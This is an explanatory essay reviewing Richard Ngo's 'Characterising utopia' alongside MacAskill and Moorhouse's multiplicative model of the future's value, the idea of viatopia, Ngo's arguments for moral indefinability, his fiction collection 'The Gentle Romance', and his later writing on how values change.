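Much depends on the 10%. In one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, which civilisation will probably miss unless people deliberately aim for it. They describe a "common-sense utopia" that has a lot in common with Ngo's. A hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything harmless, and there is no war and very little animal suffering. They then look for ways this future could still fall far short. Its population might be far too small. People might have the wrong idea of wellbeing, and fill the universe with bliss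 when friendship and knowledge matter too, or the reverse. They might also mistreat digital minds that vastly outnumber them.

Ngo's list covers some of this, since he wants trillions of people and cares about the suffering of AIs. It does less well on space, because he counts expansion into this galaxy and others as a straightforward improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some environmentalists, and some people who prioritize preventing suffering, would see it as a moral catastrophe. Even those who welcome expansion would have to decide who gets the stars. If people could claim whatever they reached first, a few might end up with nearly everything.

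MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value using gambles. A future is less than half as good as the best feasible one if an even chance of the best or extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Few people would judge this gamble better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They reply that most systematic moral theories set a standard that is hard to meet. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a civilisation that leaves most of the accessible galaxies empty loses most of the value it could have had. A theory that caps value at a low level could set an easier standard, but they think such theories have serious problems. Someone who trusts their own judgement about the gamble more than any of these theories can reasonably remain unconvinced.

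To show how one flaw could do so much damage, they treat the value of the future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Suppose a future's value is the product of its scores on ten factors. If it scores 0.8 on each, its average score is 0.8, but its value is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A single very low score is worse. In one of their examples, five factors score above 0.85 and a sixth scores 0.03, so the average is 0.78 but the value is only 0.02. They also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One future in a thousand then has a value above about 0.48, and fewer than 2% reach half that value.

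On this model, each of Ngo's improvements is still worth having if nothing else changes. Raising one of the ten factors from 0.8 to 1 raises the total from 0.11 to 0.13. But a society could achieve most of his list and still have only a small part of the possible value. The same improvement also helps more when a factor starts lower. Adding 0.1 to a factor at 0.3 increases the total by a third, while adding it to one at 0.8 increases the total by an eighth. Ngo doesn't say which parts of the future are likely to be weakest, so his list gives little help in choosing what to work on.

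Side effects also matter more when the factors multiply. If nine factors score 0.8 and one scores 0.3, a reform might raise one of the nine to 1 but halve the weak one to 0.15. The average would rise slightly, but the product would fall by more than a third.

An obvious weakness of the model is that its answer depends on how many factors someone counts. Five factors at 0.8 each multiply to 0.33, and twenty multiply to 0.01. Dividing "relationships" into friendship and romance could make the same future look worse. Multiplication also suits some goods better than others. For a utilitarian, the number of people and their average welfare do multiply, but friendships wouldn't lose value in proportion if music were a little worse. Where goods add up instead, a long list of improvements is a much better guide to how good the future would be.

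### Aiming for somewhere on the way

If the target is so narrow, people who aim at it will probably miss too, and a reader of the series asked why they shouldn't just improve their own part of the world. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes aiming for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill has in mind a period when AI far exceeds the best humans in every field and huge problems arrive together. He thinks solving the most urgent ones as they appear would leave people without a way to rank them.

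MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have "societal primary goods", which help a society whatever future its members want. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He would add conditions that help a society to change course, such as keeping many futures possible and encouraging people to reflect on their values. Ngo also lists wealth, knowledge and coordination, but as parts of a good future. MacAskill's argument gives people a reason to pursue them even if they dislike everything else Ngo describes. But Ngo says little about keeping options open for a whole society, since his guardrails protect individual lives.

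One commenter asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's formal definition makes this a fair question. A society qualifies as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, and nobody can estimate that without some idea of how good the possible outcomes are. The case for viatopia is stronger for things like low catastrophic risk, which almost any plan requires, than for good collective reflection. MacAskill wants better arguments to win over time, but another commenter, Wei Dai, observed that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

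A vision of a good future also needs an explanation of how to get there. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the EA Forum, covers proposals for a world transformed by advanced AI and finds that most lack a theory of the transition. They describe a stable end state but skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is improving quickly, people haven't finished building the means to cooperate, and someone could seize power.

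Ngo's essay also doesn't explain how to reach the future it describes. This hardly matters for some entries, because doctors can go on curing diseases without a theory of history. For others, the transition is most of the difficulty. To hold population growth down permanently, for example, people would have to create an authority strong enough to enforce the limit before they knew whether they could keep that authority accountable.

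Karnofsky expects the world to improve gradually, through many separate decisions. He suggests that someone from 300 years ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but might have felt all right about it after living through the changes one at a time. This plausibly explains how people come to accept an alien future, though they might get used to a bad one in the same way.

According to some proposals in the EA Forum survey, people will have more reason to cooperate as AI makes everyone richer, because they will gain less by fighting over shares. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that this assumes people care more about how much they have than about how they compare with others. If Ngo is right about status competition, abundance could end conflicts over food and land but leave people with more time to compete for status.

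## The questions Ngo left undecided, and his later fiction and writing on values

Besides privacy, the eight changes Ngo left undecided in the 2020 essay include people's connection with nature and their social roles. People might design new ecosystems more peaceful and beautiful than today's, but those who love nature might not recognise them as natural. Ngo would like social roles to become more flexible, or to apply only to people who choose them, though he suspects the new ones would seem bizarre to anyone alive now. Today's idea of romance might come to seem as outdated as the hierarchies of past societies.

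### Changes to what people want and who they are

Many historical utopias depended on everyone sharing one way of life, and such a society would have to condemn or ostracise anyone who broke its norms. Ngo leans towards the freedom of Banks's Culture, which he finds more intuitive for a civilisation on an astronomical scale, even though disagreement about goals would hinder his other improvements. He may not need one answer for everything, since a civilisation could let people differ about art and family life and still need everyone to obey the same limit on population growth.

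Ngo is unsure whether individuality will last, because it may be an accident of biology. Information flows very quickly within a brain and very slowly between brains, a difference he calls a relic of evolution. If technology removed that difference, people might merge into larger consciousnesses. Or they might value individuality more, because each individual would last much longer. Copying would complicate the question further, since people could create any number of near-identical versions of themselves.

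If people could change any part of their own minds, they could become who they always wanted to be, provided they resisted the pressure to remove what makes them human. Ngo has similar doubts about designing children, who would live with choices someone else made.

Ngo gives only one sentence to wireheading, the pursuit of pleasure at the expense of more complex goals, but his hopes for individual lives include both ecstasy as a normal state and the struggle for goals. Someone who was normally ecstatic might see little reason to do anything else, and would then miss out on that struggle.

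Value drift is the broadest of the eight. Ngo expects humanity's values to change a good deal unless somebody prevents it. Preventing it would mean a kind of stagnation, and he observes that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not lock in their values. But the drift could produce a world that seems weird and immoral by present standards. It also complicates the other changes, because people who edit their minds can edit the desires by which they judge the result, so nearly everyone in a society that has merged its minds or chosen permanent bliss may approve of having done so.

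### Moral indefinability

Ngo leaves the eight changes undecided, saying only that he doesn't know which directions are better. For some of them, he may just lack information. For example, nobody has lived in a large society without secrets, and a few experiments might show whether people could be happy in one. But an earlier post of his suggests that some moral questions could stay open however much people learned. This may be another reason he left the changes undecided, though he doesn't say so.

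In *Arguments for moral indefinability* (2019), Ngo claims that no ethical theory can resolve every moral dilemma acceptably and also be simple, precise and non-arbitrary. He treats a theory as a procedure that takes a moral claim and endorses it, rejects it or does neither. People want its answers to match their intuitions about particular cases, and the procedure itself to apply consistent, impartial principles. Ngo expects them eventually to relax their demands on the procedure. They might accept a theory that gives no answer to some important choices, or one that endorses a vague claim but rejects every precise version of it. They might even accept an arbitrary cutoff, using one set of principles when fewer than some number of lives are at stake and a different set above that number.

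Ngo's main argument is that moral intuitions evolved as quick responses that helped people coordinate in their ancestral environment, under pressures that sometimes conflicted. Modern dilemmas can involve far more people and far more extreme trade-offs, so principles based on those intuitions may not give consistent answers. This explains why intuitions might conflict, but not why nobody could reconcile them. People's intuitions about motion also evolved for everyday life, and physicists still found simple, precise laws that hold far beyond it, though they could check their theories against observations when intuition failed. Ngo suspects that the underlying disagreement is whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. If they are like tastes, people have no more reason to expect a simple theory of ethics than a simple theory of which foods Ngo enjoys.

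He also argues that moral concepts have no precise boundaries. Everyone knows roughly what a table is, but no definition separates tables from desks, benches and a big flat rock on stilts. He doubts that anyone will find exact criteria for contentment or boredom either. This vagueness does little harm while most cases are clear, but some of the contentious changes would turn ordinary cases into borderline ones. For example, if two people shared nearly all their memories and thoughts, it might be impossible to say whether they were still two people.

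One of Ngo's examples is whether to force future generations to hold today's values. He is glad that past generations couldn't do this, but he expects the future to disgust people alive today, just as the present would disgust their ancestors. He also sees no clear distinction between moral progress and arbitrary drift, which is a problem for the essay because there he counts moral progress as a straightforward improvement and value drift as contentious. He names some things he hopes progress would include, such as basic rights for everyone, but in doing so he judges the future by today's values.

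Ngo thinks people can act without being able to define exactly what is good. He sees utilitarianism as pointing in the right direction, towards "lots of good things", and thinks people can move that way without going as far as possible. He distrusts taking it to the limit because a utilitarian who cared only about pleasure would kill everyone who wasn't maximally happy if happier people could take their place. His own idea of welfare mixes satisfied preferences, pleasant experiences and some criteria he admits are parochial, and he feels no need to define it perfectly. As one would expect from this view, "Characterising utopia" gives a long list of goods with no formula for combining them.

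Ngo writes that the more people live worthwhile lives, the better. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100. By his principle, adding 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 20 is an improvement. If everyone then moved to 65, welfare would be more equal and its total would rise from 1,200 billion to 1,300 billion, which also seems to be an improvement. Repeating these steps leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original 10 billion.

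In 2019 Ngo listed this conflict among those that might have no satisfactory solution, but in the essay he applied the principle to trillions of people without qualification. He could reply that extra worthwhile lives are good only when nothing else gets worse, and he does want to prevent a future in which most people live at subsistence level. But someone would then have to decide how far a larger population can make up for a lower quality of life, and he offers no rule for that.

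Ngo objects to proposals to make morality precise by asking what an idealised version of each person would want after long reflection. He argues that nobody has a single idealised version, and that different ways of idealising someone could lead to very different beliefs. In the comments on a later repost, one reader accepted this but didn't see why it was a problem. The reader suggested that a person's possible future selves might find one another's values horrifying, yet each could be broadly acceptable to the person who started reflecting. That person could pick one, and the choices that felt arbitrary beforehand would seem right to the resulting self.

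This is the best reply to Ngo in the discussion, though it works better for one person than for a society. If reflection led two groups to values that horrified each other, they would still have to share a galaxy. Another commenter pointed out that reflection might never settle on a single answer. Ngo had told an earlier reader of *Arguments for moral indefinability* that reflection is a good way to find out what is best but a poor way to define it.

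### A romance that ends in a hivemind

In 2020, a reader of the essay asked for a story set in a future that did well by Ngo's measures. *The Gentle Romance*, a short story Ngo wrote in January 2025, comes close to being one. It follows a lonely programmer who becomes part of a hivemind, a group of minds linked so closely that they think as one. Ngo doesn't mention the essay in the story, so the parallels are inferences.

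The man starts by using an AI assistant in his augmented-reality glasses, and complains to it that even people with good salaries and healthcare are often just killing time until they die. The assistant answers that a richer world will put more effort into fixing social problems. That answer is more hopeful than the essay, in which Ngo suspected that material progress often makes social life worse. In the story, technology helps the man read faces and remember conversations, until he feels able to join a book club.

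The man then finds a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, and calls it his meta-self. Ngo had imagined a similar assistant in the essay, to help people stick to choices they endorse. The meta-self also illustrates Ngo's doubts about idealised selves, because what the man would think on reflection depends partly on what he decides to tell it. At first it calls him an idiot, as he often calls himself. After he spends a few days recording only gentle messages, its predictions become kinder, and he becomes kinder too.

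Brain scanners let him hear his drives to be respected, to be good and to be desired as separate voices. In the essay, Ngo had hoped to end this kind of conflict within the mind. The man gets there by listening to the frightened and ashamed parts of himself instead of overruling them. (Ngo names Richard Schwartz, who developed a form of psychotherapy along these lines, as one of the story's inspirations.)

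At the book club he meets Elena, whom he later marries. He runs copies of parts of his mind in the cloud, worries about shutting them down, and gets a brain implant to keep their memories. Safeguards make him check every edit two or three times, like the guardrails Ngo wanted for long lives. Eventually the couple let their bodies die and live entirely in virtual worlds. They can already reach almost all of each other's memories and emotions, but they want even less separation, so they hold a second wedding and become a single mind. This mind works backwards to the couple's infancies and merges those in three different ways to create three children, an extreme case of designing one's offspring.

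The merged mind hesitates to join the hivemind because part of it has always wanted to be special. It then realises that it wanted this only so that it could belong somewhere. This is an attractive answer to the status competition that troubled Ngo in 2020, at least within one hivemind. But millions of hiveminds soon exist, and they could compete with each other.

When humanity decides to settle other stars, the members of the hivemind can't agree on whether exploration matters more than stability. They separate temporarily so that each original member can decide alone. The man is alone for the first time in decades and feels lonely. He chooses at once, sure that Elena will feel the same, and looks forward to growing larger and travelling further. Ngo breaks off the story mid-sentence while the man is thinking of his younger self with love, as the assistant had predicted he would.

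The hivemind's members can separate, so none of them has permanently lost their individuality, and they need that individuality to settle a real disagreement about values. But the man's enthusiasm is weak evidence that merging was good for him, since the hivemind has had years to shape what he wants. He finds each change acceptable when he makes it, but the young man who shuddered at the thought of an AI watching him never gets to judge the whole sequence. The defence of idealised selves depended on the original person finding them acceptable.

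The story also makes it harder to apply Ngo's view that more people are better. If a merged couple counts as one person, their second wedding reduced the population by one. The new colonies, each close to a single organism made of a billion minds, would reduce it much further.

### What readers doubted

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether the ending is happy. Some found it horrifying because they saw the man as a puppet whose only help comes from technology, and thought that he and Elena die in the hospital while copies of them carry on. One defender replied that the characters can think before each step, that nobody puts them under extreme pressure, and that someone who changes gradually enough is still the same person. Both sides can accept the same events, so more detail about them wouldn't settle the disagreement.

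Another reader objected to Ngo's image of the couple's minds intertwining like the roots of two trees, because trees often kill their neighbours. The reader wondered which partner had spiritually died. Ngo replied that trees strangle each other because they aren't intelligent enough to cooperate, and that symbiosis doesn't have to end that way. He thinks people could gain enormously from it if they were careful and skilful. Very few people are at present, and he wanted to show AI supplying most of the skill. Someone else raised the danger that a destructive idea could spread through a hivemind in milliseconds, which even skilled members might struggle with.

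One reader asked what laws, or what kind of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), could bring about such a world. The AIs in the story understand people extremely well, yet the man keeps a job talking to software users after the AIs surpass him at coding, and by the end the AIs have almost disappeared. Ngo didn't reply to the comment. The reader later found an interviewer's remark that Ngo wasn't attached to the ideas in his stories and didn't claim they would happen, and concluded that the questions had no answers. Like most of the positive visions in the 2026 EA Forum survey, the story leaves out how people got through the dangerous period.

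### The collection

*The Gentle Romance* (Ngo, 2025) collects 22 pieces of fiction, most of them revised from versions Ngo had posted online. In his *Book Announcement*, he describes their common theme as the struggle to hold on to one's identity through radical technological change. The title story is an odd example, since the man in it gives up more of his separate identity at almost every stage and is happier as a result.

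"Kuhn's Ladder", one of three new stories, is set in a simulated utopia that develops inexplicable glitches that seem designed to remain hidden. The premise is relevant to Ngo's 2020 suggestion that virtual life might be the most complete way to secure health and wealth, because people who live in a simulation depend on whoever or whatever runs it and may be unable to check how good their world really is. In "Lentando", also new, a consultant's copies struggle to hold the world together before they are deleted. The man in the title story worries about copies like these.

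The reviewer in *The Gentle Romance Book Review* reads the collection as a range of possibilities, not literal predictions, but calls a hivemind the "natural conclusion" of the man's integration with technology. Ngo was less sure in the essay, where he thought closer links might lead people to value individuality more. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Rewarding sci-fi book*, found more insights per page in the collection than in anything else he had read for a long while. Barker, however, in a review on his own site also titled *The Gentle Romance*, admits he understood almost none of the stories.

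### How values change and minds disagree

Ngo's later research is mainly about AI, but some of it concerns how any mind changes its values or handles internal conflict. He doesn't apply this work to the essay, so the applications here are also inferences.

*Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone who cares about the people around them might come to care about everyone. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. Simplicity trades off against preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. A person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful.

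One commenter asked why anyone would let this happen, since learning that three things you value all follow from a fourth gives you no reason to care about the fourth instead. Ngo answered that people's values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. People who keep their values unchanged will lack clear answers in many cases, but simplifying them may lead people to value something quite different. He had described a similar choice in 2019, between respecting intuitions and having a precise theory. He told another reader that either extreme would be undesirable, and that finding the right balance will probably require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

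His account suggests a rough test for value drift. A change might count as progress rather than drift if the new values extend what people already cared about. But this test would be too permissive, because the utilitarian who lies can also trace the new values back to the old ones.

Values might also stop changing. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo uses Bostrom's argument that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to protect those goals from change, because this generally makes the goals easier to achieve. People who could edit their own minds might therefore fix their present values, and the assumption in "Characterising utopia" that values will drift by default would no longer hold.

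In 2025 Ngo sketched a broader theory, in which every agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. He wants the same principles to cover the parts of a mind, whole people, companies and civilisations. In one example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to combine into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their interests. If there are *n* cakes and Alice gets *a* of them, the sum is

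w_A × a + w_B × (n − a) = w_B × n + (w_A − w_B) × a.

Whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight gets every cake. If the weights are equal, the new agent doesn't care how it divides the cakes, because the sum includes no term for fairness. A commenter objected that if each extra cake mattered less than the last, the sum would favour sharing. Ngo accepted this, but replied that people in real negotiations could gain by lying, and that anyone who ended up with nothing would have a reason to break the deal. He prefers procedures that leave each party some control and give them no reason to cheat, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

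The hivemind in the story works more like this than like a single maximiser. When its members disagree about the stars, they return the decision to each individual rather than adding up their preferences and all going the same way. A society that wanted both unity and freedom could do the same for some questions, but this would help less with value drift, because future generations can't help negotiate the values they will inherit.
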